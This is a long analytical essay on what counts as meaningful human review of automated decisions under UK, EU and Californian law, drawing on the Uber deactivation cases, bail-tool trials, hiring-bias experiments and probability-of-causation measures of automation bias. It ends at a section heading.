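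Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, Article 22C lists the safeguards for other automated decisions, and Article 22D lets a minister specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

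The statute does not specify what a reviewer needs. According to the UK regulator's guidance on AI, which was written under the earlier wording, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it against other factors. The point about profiling is a little odd, because it measures how much the software contributed, not how well the person worked. An officer who spends an hour on each file may still be using a score produced entirely by profiling.

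California's privacy regulations are the most exact. For a business to claim human involvement, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An officer who could open the file but never does would fail this test, because the reviewer has to carry out the analysis.

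Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, the firm that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

| | Authority | Competence | Information | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
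| EU guidelines on Article 22 | To change the decision | Required | All relevant data | No routine use of the output |
| UK regulator's guidance | To go against the recommendation | Required | Input data and additional factors | Must weigh the recommendation |
| California | To make or change the decision | Must know how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Not mentioned |
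| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To disregard, override or reverse the output | Required, with training | What the system can and cannot do | Awareness of automation bias |

Time has no column because the European guidelines, the UK statute, California's definition and the AI Act do not list it as a requirement. This omission is surprising, because if the loan officer has one hour for the 200 marked files, each gets 18 seconds, and more authority or training will not help much. A court could probably still find the review inadequate, since nobody can consider all the relevant data in 18 seconds, but it would be simpler to require enough time directly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explicitly counts time and resources among the organisational conditions for effective oversight.

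The table also leaves out motive. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites an account by Sterz and colleagues in which overseers need understanding, power, the self-control to act on their own judgement, and intentions that fit the purpose of oversight. An officer who expects blame whenever they overrule a mark and the borrower defaults may have everything in the table and still sign rather than overrule.

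### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether humans had genuinely reviewed Uber's decisions to deactivate four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software first detected signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that internal protocols required the team to analyse other facts as well as the software's information.

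For three of the drivers, the court held that the decisions were solely automated and that Uber had breached Article 22. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the work of its team in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding.

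On paper, these reviewers seem to have had authority and access to information, but Uber lost because it could not show that they had used either. The court was right to put the burden of proof on Uber, since a driver in London cannot find out what happened in an office in Poland.

The fourth driver lost because the court found it plausible enough that a human had really intervened. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. Interviews also helped Austria's employment service when a court found that its AMAS system did not make the decisions. An interview is fairly good evidence of review because it can bring in facts the software never had, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer was open to changing the result.

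The court read the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision as covering only decisions that are solely automated. Because of its finding on human review, Uber therefore had to explain the logic to the three drivers whose review was symbolic, but not to the one it had interviewed. Metikoš disagrees with this reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes. The interview let the fourth driver respond, but the driver could have responded better knowing how the software had come to flag them.

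### A fine of €825 million

The next Uber case concerned decisions made with no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these automated decisions.

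The case began when the human rights league LDH took complaints from 171 French drivers to CNIL, the French regulator. It reached the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber disputes much of this. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, it told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it closed no account suspended for fraud permanently without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

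That figure covers only one year and one reason, and leaves out everyone the software suspended temporarily for suspected fraud. It also counts against Uber, because 126 cases a year is about ten a month, and a careful human decision in each would have cost the company very little. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, under half the legal maximum.

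Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. If the judges accept that people did review the permanent deactivations, they may have to decide how thorough those reviews were, as the Amsterdam court did in 2023. They will have little reason to assess human review if they accept the regulator's account that no one reviewed the deactivations.

Sterling reports that the digital rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers. The drivers may then face the but-for problem, since Uber could argue that a careful reviewer would have suspended some of them anyway. The regulator did not need to settle that question before imposing a fine.

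Another collective claim, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), challenges the software that sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. A person could easily review ten deactivations a month but could hardly review every ride offer, so any protection for drivers over those offers would have to come from the rules built into the software or from a right to complain later.

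Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. National regulators can choose whether to join and have not yet agreed on a common method. Those that join will look at the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and at candidates' access to their data. Privacy Track advises employers to examine what recruiters do in practice, including how long they spend on each candidate and whether disagreeing with the tool causes them trouble. It also points out that a tool can decide the outcome of an application without rejecting anyone, by hiding low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view.

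### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two roles a reviewer can have. The role is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce a decision without the reviewer, and *corrective* if the process produces decisions by default but the reviewer can prevent or change them.

Suppose the lender's software prepares refusal letters. The officer is a gate if no letter goes out until the officer approves it, and a switch if the letters go out after 24 hours unless the officer stops them. Baum and Laux argue that these are different kinds of role, although an older scale of automation treats the two arrangements as neighbouring levels because the machine has only slightly more power in the second.

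But a gate need not involve a judgement. Whether the officer's click is necessary depends on what would happen without it. Whether it expresses a judgement depends on whether the officer would have clicked differently for a different applicant. In the notation used earlier for the but-for test, *D*(*s*, *x*) is the officer's decision given the output *s* and the other information *x*. An officer who only signs follows the rule

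*D*(*s*, *x*) = *s* for every *x*.

The click is needed each time, yet nothing in the file can affect it. An officer exercises judgement over a mark only if there are two files, *x* and *x*′, that could realistically arrive with that mark and for which

*D*(*s*, *x*) ≠ *D*(*s*, *x*′).

The difference between the files must also be relevant to lending. The officer who spared ten applicants because they telephoned was not responding to their ability to repay. A careful officer can agree with the software 95% of the time and still meet this condition, because a different file would have led to a different answer. A trial with reversed marks would show whether an officer meets the condition.

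Chiodo and colleagues sort the same arrangements differently, using the theory of computation. They treat the software as a machine that can pause and put questions to a person. A question is *real* only if the possible answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the option to stop the machine does not count as an answer. This gives them three designs:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real questions. The person can let it continue or stop it.
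- In *endpoint action*, the machine asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the output.
- In *involved interaction*, the machine asks several real questions and continues working between them.

Their example is a route planner, which can propose one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver step by step. Similarly, a loan officer might only be able to approve or block a prepared refusal, or might choose between a refusal, a smaller loan and the full amount. In a design that involves the officer more, they could enter new payslips, correct the record of a debt and ask for a new assessment before deciding.

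Baum and Laux classify an officer who can only approve or block a refusal as a gate, a necessary part of every decision, but Chiodo and colleagues classify the same officer as a trivial monitor, who contributes nothing to the decision's content. Both descriptions are accurate, which is a good reason not to treat a required sign-off as proof of human judgement.

Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction because each question gives the person some insight into what the software is doing. They admit that this approach makes responsibility harder to trace, since a bad result might come from any of the exchanges. A firm could also ask reviewers many pointless questions to make them look involved. The taxonomy can identify designs that cannot work, such as a screen whose only options are "approve" and "stop", but it can't show whether an officer who has a real choice ever exercises it.

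Neither scheme guarantees independence. Baum and Laux discuss a hospital doctor who can override any alert from a warning system, but has worked with it for so long that its model partly shapes how the doctor recognises danger. A loan officer who has read thousands of marks might similarly come to regard a recent change of address as suspicious only because the software counts it against applicants. One remedy is to have a second person, who does not sign refusals, look for patterns across many cases. Colorado's proposal to credit judgements recorded before the officer sees the output addresses the short-term version of this problem, but not habits learned over years.

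### Whether Article 14 takes a system outside Article 22

A lender that meets the AI Act's oversight duties might expect to escape Article 22 as well, because its decisions would not seem solely automated if a trained person had the authority to override the software. The EU's data protection authorities gave this view some support in a 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act, where they said that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right in Article 22.

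After *SCHUFA*, the test is whether the final decision drew decisively on the automated output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that complying with Articles 14 and 26 of the Act does not settle that question. Those articles cover how the provider designs the system and whom the deployer assigns to oversee it, so a lender can satisfy both while its officers follow the system's output every time. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR's rules in place, so it creates no exemption from them.

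Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. But overseers can know about this tendency and still give in to it, and Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to show that awareness makes them rely on the system less. Laux and Ruschemeier add that even proving the bias would be difficult, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been.

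Relying on *SCHUFA* needs some care because that case involved three parties: the applicant, the lender and a separate agency that produced the score. When a lender runs its own software, it is less clear that the Court would treat the score, rather than the lender's refusal, as the decision. The traditional question would then be whether a person was meaningfully involved in the refusal, and good oversight could be enough to show that someone was.

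The distinction between gates and switches supports their conclusion without relying on *SCHUFA*. Baum and Laux argue that human oversight under Article 14 is corrective, so an overseer need not take part in every decision. Suppose the lender's software sends refusals automatically after 24 hours, and a well-trained overseer examines 20 of the 200 in that time and stops five. This might be effective oversight, and may well protect applicants better than an officer who signs all 200 unread. But nobody looked at the other 180 refusals, so it would be hard to deny that those were solely automated, however skilled the overseer was.

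So the argument succeeds, but only in showing that compliance is not enough by itself. A lender's records under Article 26 would still be useful evidence that its reviewers had the authority and training to disagree. The Austrian court in the AMAS case gave considerable weight to evidence of that kind. The Amsterdam court wanted to see what Uber's reviewers had done, which seems the better approach because it would show whether a lender's officers use their powers. A lender could also breach the AI Act by documenting its system badly and still stay outside Article 22 if a conscientious officer decided every application.

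### Whether strict standards drive out the human

A demanding standard for review could leave applicants worse off. If a hurried officer's review no longer takes a loan decision outside Article 22, the lender gains little legally from employing the officer. It might then fully automate the decision instead of paying for better reviews, and applicants would lose whatever protection the hurried officer gave them.

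Suppose it takes half an hour to read a file properly. Reading 200 marked files would take 100 hours, while signing them unread would take one hour. The lender could instead automate all 200 refusals and offer a human review on request, which would take 20 hours if 40 applicants asked for one. Removing the officer who only signed would change ten outcomes, those of the applicants who telephoned, and some of them might win their reviews anyway. Many of the other applicants would be better off because they would gain the right to have a person read their file.

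But review on request depends on people knowing they can ask for it. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch regulator did not know they had a right to human intervention. The people who know and complain are also not necessarily the ones the software judged wrongly.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lenient standard, which exempts systems with a human role, encourages firms to say their systems have a "human in the loop" without saying what that person does. A nominal reviewer can also end up taking the blame. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, and liability fell on the car's operator rather than on Uber. Chiodo and colleagues report that the car first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a human reaction takes. The operator was allegedly watching a phone, but Uber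 had designed a job that required staying alert for long periods with nothing to do.

A reviewer who falls short of the standard but still catches some mistakes is a harder case. If the officer spends five minutes on each file and corrects six wrong marks out of 200, replacing the officer with software would harm six people. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the lender gets no credit for those corrections.

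A lender is more likely to drop the officer if it can easily automate lawfully. In the UK, it can now automate most significant decisions that don't involve sensitive data, provided it offers the safeguards in Article 22C. In the EU, it still needs one of the three grounds in Article 22, though the Digital Omnibus could make the contract ground easier to use. That would strengthen the objection, because full automation would become cheaper while strict review stayed expensive.

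From December 2027, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act will require a competent person to oversee software used for credit scoring and recruitment. A lender could still stop having an officer sign each refusal letter, but someone would have to be able to intervene in the system.

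## How far people follow AI outputs

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI output. A lender can calculate it from its own records, so it is often the only figure available. Lenders A and B both refused 95% of the applicants marked "refuse", but the marks changed ten decisions at one and 130 at the other. Measuring influence therefore requires finding out what the officer would have decided without the output.

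### Similar influence, different agreement rates

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this on bail decisions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The court can demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The court commissioner and the lawyers on both sides could see the recommendation in only a random half of hearings, but the researchers knew it for all of them.

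Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from 1,891 of these hearings. The decision matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the commissioner saw it and 70% of the time when nobody in the courtroom had seen it. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by less than six percentage points.

A larger trial of the same tool in Utah started from a very different level of agreement between judges and the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in which judges decided from the papers alone, without a hearing. Its figures imply that decisions matched the recommendation about 42% of the time when judges had not seen it and 48% when they had. The judges were much harsher than the tool, refusing to release people without bail in 72% of the cases where they saw a recommendation to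 do so.

Showing judges the PSA shifted their agreement with its recommendation by about six points in both Wisconsin and Utah, although comparing agreement rates alone would make it seem far more influential in Wisconsin. Six points is the net change, so if the recommendation also led some judges to decide against it, it changed more decisions than that.

In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the final results of the Dane County trial, which took in cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. They call the PSA's effect on decisions modest, but it was larger for some people. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the court saw the PSA, compared with 58% when it did not. The tool had no measurable effect on new crime, missed court dates or days in jail.

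### Ways to measure influence

A lender could copy the Dane County design by hiding the marks on a random half of its applications. It would learn the marks' average effect, but not which applicants they affected, because nobody can observe the same application with the mark both shown and hidden.

If officers record a decision before they see the mark, as one of Colorado's draft standards encouraged, there are two decisions to compare for each applicant. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in courts, mentions a similar laboratory experiment in which participants changed their prediction in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The method may understate influence in ordinary work, because someone who has just written "approve" may not want to reverse it a minute later. An officer who knows the mark is coming might also write down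 a careless guess.

The lender could instead reverse some of the marks to identify officers who sign anything, but doing this to real applicants would be wrong, so it would have to use old or invented files. Officers who suspect a test will probably read those files more carefully than usual.

### The probability of necessity

A court needs to estimate, from an average effect, the chance that the mark changed the outcome for one person. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the *probability of necessity* as the chance that an event would not have happened without a given cause, given that both happened. For a refused applicant, it is the chance that the officer would have granted the loan if the mark had been hidden.

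Let *p*₁ be the refusal rate among marked applicants when the officer sees the mark, and *p*₀ the rate when the mark is hidden. If chance decides who sees what, and showing the mark does not lower the refusal rate, the probability of necessity (PN) lies between two bounds:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

At lender B, *p*₁ is 0.95 and *p*₀ is 0.30, so the lower bound is (0.95 − 0.30)/0.95, or 68%. The upper bound is 0.70/0.95, or 74%. At lender A, *p*₀ is 0.90, and the bounds are 5% and 11%.

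There are two bounds because we can't tell from the rates which applicants got a different decision. Of lender A's 200 marked applicants, the officer would refuse 180 and approve 20 with the marks hidden, and refuse 190 with the marks shown. The simplest explanation is that the mark turned ten approvals into refusals, so it was necessary for 5% of the 190 refusals. But it might have turned all 20 approvals into refusals and ten of the refusals into approvals. The total would still be 190, but the mark would have been necessary for 20 of them, or 11%.

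If the mark never prevents a refusal, the lower bound is the exact answer. That assumption is reasonable for an officer who usually follows the software, but less safe for one who distrusts it, since the mark might prompt that officer to reread a file and find a reason to lend.

The assumption does not change who wins in the cases of lenders A and B, because both of lender A's bounds are below 50% and both of lender B's are above it. But suppose a third lender refuses 80% of marked applicants when its officer sees the marks and 50% when they are hidden. Its bounds are 38% and 63%, so the case could depend on whether the judge believes a mark ever helps an applicant.

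Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a simpler rule, holding a defendant responsible if exposure to something more than doubles the risk of harm. If the people exposed are otherwise like everyone else, more than doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity above 50%. Lender B's marks more than triple the risk of refusal, so they meet this rule. The rule is cautious, because the probability can exceed 50% even when the risk rises by less.

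The same calculation for the two bail trials gives much wider ranges:

| Setting | Result | Rate when hidden | Rate when shown | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A, marked "refuse" | Refusal | 90% | 95% | 5% | 11% |
| Lender B, marked "refuse" | Refusal | 30% | 95% | 68% | 74% |
| Dane County, bail recommended | Cash bail | 43% | 52% | 16% | 100% |
| Utah, release recommended | Release without bail | 20% | 28% | 28% | 100% |

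The upper bound is right in Dane County only if recommending bail spared everyone who would otherwise have had to pay it and imposed it on an entirely different group. Few people would believe that, so the true figure is probably close to 16%, but the trial alone cannot rule out the upper bound. The bounds also ignore sampling error, which matters when the difference between the rates is small.

### How strong the mark is

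Tian and Pearl define a companion measure, the *probability of sufficiency*. Here it is the chance that someone who got a loan with the mark hidden would have been refused if the officer had seen it. If the mark never prevents a refusal, this is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀).

At lender B, 93% (0.65/0.70) of the marked applicants who would have got a loan without the marks were refused because of the marks. At lender A the figure is 50% (0.05/0.10), or ten of 20 applicants, which is ten times the probability of necessity there. The marks change few decisions at lender A mainly because few marked applicants would have got a loan without them, not because the officer is especially good at resisting them. In Dane County, the corresponding figure for a recommendation of bail is only about 15%.

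A regulator should probably look first at the probability of sufficiency, which indicates what would happen if a fault led the software to mark people who ought to get loans. But lender A's 50% describes the few applicants whom the software marked and the officer would have approved, and a new fault might affect people with quite different files.

### When an average is wrong about one person

Tian and Pearl also invented a lawsuit over a man who died after taking a drug, to show how badly a clinical trial can mislead a court. In the trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned to take the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 assigned to go without it. The usual calculation gives a 12.5% chance that the drug was necessary for the man's death. Outside the trial, where patients chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users died.

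The two sets of figures together imply that the drug was necessary for every death among people who chose it. There were as many users as non-users, so the 28 deaths among non-users already account for all of the 14 in 1,000 people who would have died without the drug, leaving none among the users.

Something similar could happen at a lender whose officer chooses when to look at the score. Suppose 200 applicants have low scores. For 100 of them, the file is so weak that the officer never opens the score, and the officer refuses 60. The other 100 files are borderline, so the officer opens the score and refuses 50. The lender then runs a trial with similar applicants, in which the officer refuses 60 of 200 when every score is hidden and 112 of 200 when every score is shown.

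The trial alone gives a probability of necessity of 46%, assuming that a low score never helps anyone, so a refused applicant would narrowly lose in court. But in ordinary work the officer refused 60 people without opening their scores, as many as the officer refuses when all the scores are hidden. So the officer would have refused none of the borderline applicants without a score, and the score was necessary for all 50 refusals in that group. A court would need the lender's ordinary logs as well as the trial to discover this.

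Details about the applicant can help too. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds by using other measured characteristics of the people in a study. Say that half of lender B's 200 marked applicants have stable incomes. The officer refuses 10 of these 100 with the marks hidden and all 100 with the marks shown. Of the other 100, the officer refuses 50 with the marks hidden and 90 with them shown. The overall rates are still 30% and 95%, and on those figures a refused applicant from either group would have won. When income is taken into account, the probability of necessity is exactly 90% for a refused applicant with a stable income, but somewhere between 44% and 56% for one without.

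### Figures from real workplaces

The best-known figures from real-world use are several years old. Poland's employment offices once used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed the profile in fewer than one in a hundred cases. Spain's police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will attack her again. The Eticas Foundation found in a 2022 audit that officers kept the software's rating about 95% of the time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

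None of these figures is a reliable guide to a current system. Poland abolished its profiling in 2019, and Spain has since introduced a new version of VioGén. The figures also measure different things. The Polish and Spanish figures are agreement rates without a comparison group, so they have the weakness that the bail trials exposed. Cigna's figure is better evidence that nobody had read the files, since no doctor can study a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, but it doesn't show how many claims a doctor would have approved after reading them.

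More recent evidence from German banks shows why a single agreement rate for a whole lender can mean very little. For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) held 13 interviews with 19 experts, about half of them bank employees, on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The banks' software gives each application a green, yellow or red light based on rules set by management. The interviewees said it does not use machine learning, although some staff who worked with it called it AI.

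Their German-language report on the same research, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025), says that front-desk staff have effectively no discretion when the light is clearly green or red. They could look up the underlying score but seldom do. Someone more senior reviews a red light only if the front desk spots an exceptional case or the customer insists. Yellow applications go to risk analysts, who make one or two decisions a day, see all the information the bank has, and are largely free to ignore the rating.

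A bank like this would have an agreement rate close to 100% on its clear cases, but that rate would mainly reflect the bank's own policy. An experiment on the front-desk staff would make little sense because they must follow the light whatever they think of it. It would make more sense to test the analysts, but they see the applications for which the software gives no firm recommendation.

The exceptions can matter a great deal to the people concerned. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would comfortably cover the gap, but the software registered only that he had no income. But human discretion does not always favour the customer. The same adviser had heard colleagues turn down a business because another firm in its sector had once defaulted. The researchers give no override rates and warn that their interviews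 cover only a small part of the industry.

### Experiments with biased recommendations

In 2025 Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington and colleagues tested whether people copy an AI system's racial bias when they choose job candidates. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Four of the five were qualified and had equal credentials, and details such as names signalled their race. Participants had no AI recommendations in the first round and saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones in the others. The researchers simulated the recommendations so that they could control the bias.

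*BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, reports that participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates without AI, but chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time when given biased recommendations. If "equal rates" means 50%, the probability that a favoured candidate who was chosen would not have been chosen without the AI is between 44% and 56%. This estimate is rough because participants chose three people at once. Still, people who follow a recommendation 90% of the time could have made about half of those choices anyway.

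For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants twelve times. A third of the participants had no AI, a third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game about repaying a loan, and participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

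The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias about nationality. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. That is discouraging for laws that depend on making reviewers aware of a system's faults. But the generic AI predicted performance more accurately, and participants were paid for picking good performers. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair.

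The Commission's two descriptions of the same experiment can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In an earlier summary, EU Policy Lab (2024) said that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow a fair system as an unfair one. People who follow two systems equally often may follow neither very much. To learn how much the advice mattered, one has to compare the overseers' decisions with those of the group that had no AI.

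In medicine, Bauer cites a randomised crossover trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of their errors, so it doesn't show how often they followed bad advice. If they made few errors, they may have done so only occasionally. A crossover design, in which the same people work with and without the AI, is useful for studying individual decisions. If a clinician reads the same scan both ways, with enough time in between to forget it, researchers come close to seeing what that person would have decided without the output.

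### Why the results disagree

Field data from Poland and Spain suggest that people almost always go along with the software, while the bail trials suggest that it seldom changes their minds. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can agree with software without being influenced by it. The Polish clerks might have assigned most people to the same profiles without a computer, but nobody ran a trial to find out.

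The experiments also disagree with each other, and the most likely explanation is that people had different amounts of other information. In the hiring experiment, the qualified candidates were equally good, so the recommendation was one of the few ways to choose between them. A commissioner in Dane County had the charges, the criminal history and arguments from two lawyers. Judges, unlike front-desk staff at a bank, also have the training and authority to disagree. I expect a loan officer with a full file and half an hour to behave more like the commissioner, and one with 18 seconds to behave more like the participants in the hiring experiment.

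Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, and that judges do not seem to rely on them too heavily. In one study they cover, a tool's influence declined over time. These findings are reassuring about American courts, but they are weak evidence about lenders or employers. The average effect could also be small even if a few judges follow every recommendation. Frequent disagreement with a tool does not show good judgement either. In another study they describe, judges who predicted misconduct poorly were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address revealed little about the risk.

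### Evidence about a single refusal

An applicant who sues over one refusal can get field data more easily than experimental results, although experiments are more informative. An agreement rate of 95% might support a presumption like the one the German Federal Court adopted, but it cannot show in which refusals the marks changed the outcome. A log showing that the officer spent two seconds on the file is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show what the officer would have done after reading the file.

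A trial at the same lender can be used to estimate how likely that is, but a trial elsewhere is of little use because the effect depends on the officers, their workload and the other information they have. The best evidence would be a decision that the officer recorded for this applicant before seeing the mark.

### When the software also writes the file

The tools in these experiments produced scores or simple recommendations, and most of the trials took place before 2025. Employers now also ask language models to summarise candidates, draft selection criteria and rank applicants, as *BiasLab* points out. None of the trials described here tested a current model in that role, so their figures may understate or overstate how far people follow one. A fluent explanation might persuade people more than a number does, or it might give a careful reader more to check.

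Language models also make influence harder to measure. In Dane County, the commissioner still had the same charges and the same lawyers when the recommendation was hidden. But if a model both summarises a loan application and recommends refusal, an officer who doesn't see the recommendation still has the model's summary. If that summary mentions three missed payments but omits the illness that caused them, the officer could refuse the loan with or without the recommendation. A trial that hid only the recommendation would then find that it had no effect, even though the software had determined the outcome. A proper comparison would have to give some officers the original documents instead of the summary.

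## The tests compared on four hard cases

An official who reads only a language model's summary of a file may reach the result that the summary points to, even though the software recommended nothing. This is one of four cases that separate the legal tests:

- In the *shortlist* case, software ranks 500 job applicants. A recruiter reads the top 20 applications, invites five people to interview and rejects the other 495.
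- In the *two-vendor* case, a lender uses tools from two vendors and refuses anyone whom either tool marks "refuse". Both tools mark the same applicant.
- In the *diagnosis* case, software classifies a tumour on a scan as harmless. The doctor accepts this and sends the patient home, but would have made the same mistake without the software.
- In the *benefits* case, a language model summarises an application for sickness benefit and drafts a refusal letter, without a labelled recommendation. An official reads the summary and signs the letter.

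The table shows whether the AI output counts under each test.

| Case | Determining role | But-for | NESS | Substantial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist (the 480 unread applicants) | Yes | Almost never a cause of losing an interview | Yes | Yes |
| Two-vendor | Yes, both marks | No, neither mark | Yes, both marks | Yes, both marks |
| Diagnosis | Only if the doctor usually follows the software | No, compared with no software; probably yes, compared with a correct diagnosis | Yes | Probably, despite the Second Restatement's wording |
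| Benefits | Yes, if officials nearly always send the drafted result | Depends on what the full file would have led to | Yes, if the official relied on the summary or the letter | The letter yes, the summary perhaps |

### The 480 unread applications

A rank of 21 or lower always leads to rejection, so the ranking plays a determining role for 480 people. It probably doesn't for the top 20, since the recruiter reads their applications and still rejects 15 of them.

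The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found much the same split among real employers. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions. In practice, hiring managers concentrated on high scorers and often rejected low scorers after a glance or without looking at all. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even if the same manager considers the high scorers properly. *SCHUFA* left open how to deal with this kind of selective automation, which *Is That Your Final Decision?* had described. The ICO assesses each candidate separately, so a manager who ignores 480 applications does not make up for it by reading another 20 carefully.

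Ropes & Gray, a law firm, discusses a similar case in which a manager glances at a shortlist of ten from 500 CVs and invites all ten, so even the successful candidates get no real review. The firm concludes that this is likely to be automated decision-making under both EU and UK law.

The but-for test gives a very different answer because there are only five interviews. 495 people would miss out whatever replaced the ranking, so at most five of the 480 lost an interview because of the ranking. If the recruiter had picked 20 applications at random, each applicant would have had a 4% chance of being read and a 1% chance of an interview.

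Even an obvious error may not be enough to prove that the software changed the outcome. Suppose it misreads an applicant's degree and ranks her 300th instead of 12th. The error is a but-for cause of the recruiter not reading her application. But only a quarter of the top 20 get interviews, so she can't show that she would probably have got one.

Under the NESS test, a low rank and the recruiter's habit of reading only 20 applications are together enough for a rejection, so the rank is a cause of all 480 rejections. Some applicants had weak CVs, but those CVs had no effect because nobody opened them. The ranking is also a substantial factor, since nothing else about these applicants affected what the recruiter did.

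### Two marks, either of them enough

Each vendor can say that the other's mark would have led to a refusal anyway, so neither mark is a but-for cause. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the marks were right. If one vendor confused the applicant with somebody else but the other correctly reported her missed payments, the lender had a good reason to refuse her, and the first vendor's mistake probably did her no harm. If both vendors confused her with somebody else, she should have got the loan, but she loses against both because correcting either mistake alone would have changed nothing. She would have won against either vendor if it had been the only one to mark her.

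Under the NESS test, both marks count as causes in either situation. The test therefore lets a court hold two careless vendors responsible, but the court needs a separate rule about loss to protect a vendor whose mistake made no difference. Both marks also count as causes under the substantial factor test, because the Second Restatement makes an exception for two sufficient forces.

Some of these results reverse if the lender refuses people only when both tools mark them. Suppose vendor A's tool marks 200 people, and vendor B's marks 120 of the same people. Both marks are then but-for causes of all 120 refusals. But only 60% of vendor A's marks end in refusal, which falls short of "almost all". Vendor A could therefore argue that its tool does not play a determining role, even though the software still settles every refusal.

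### A mistake the doctor would have made anyway

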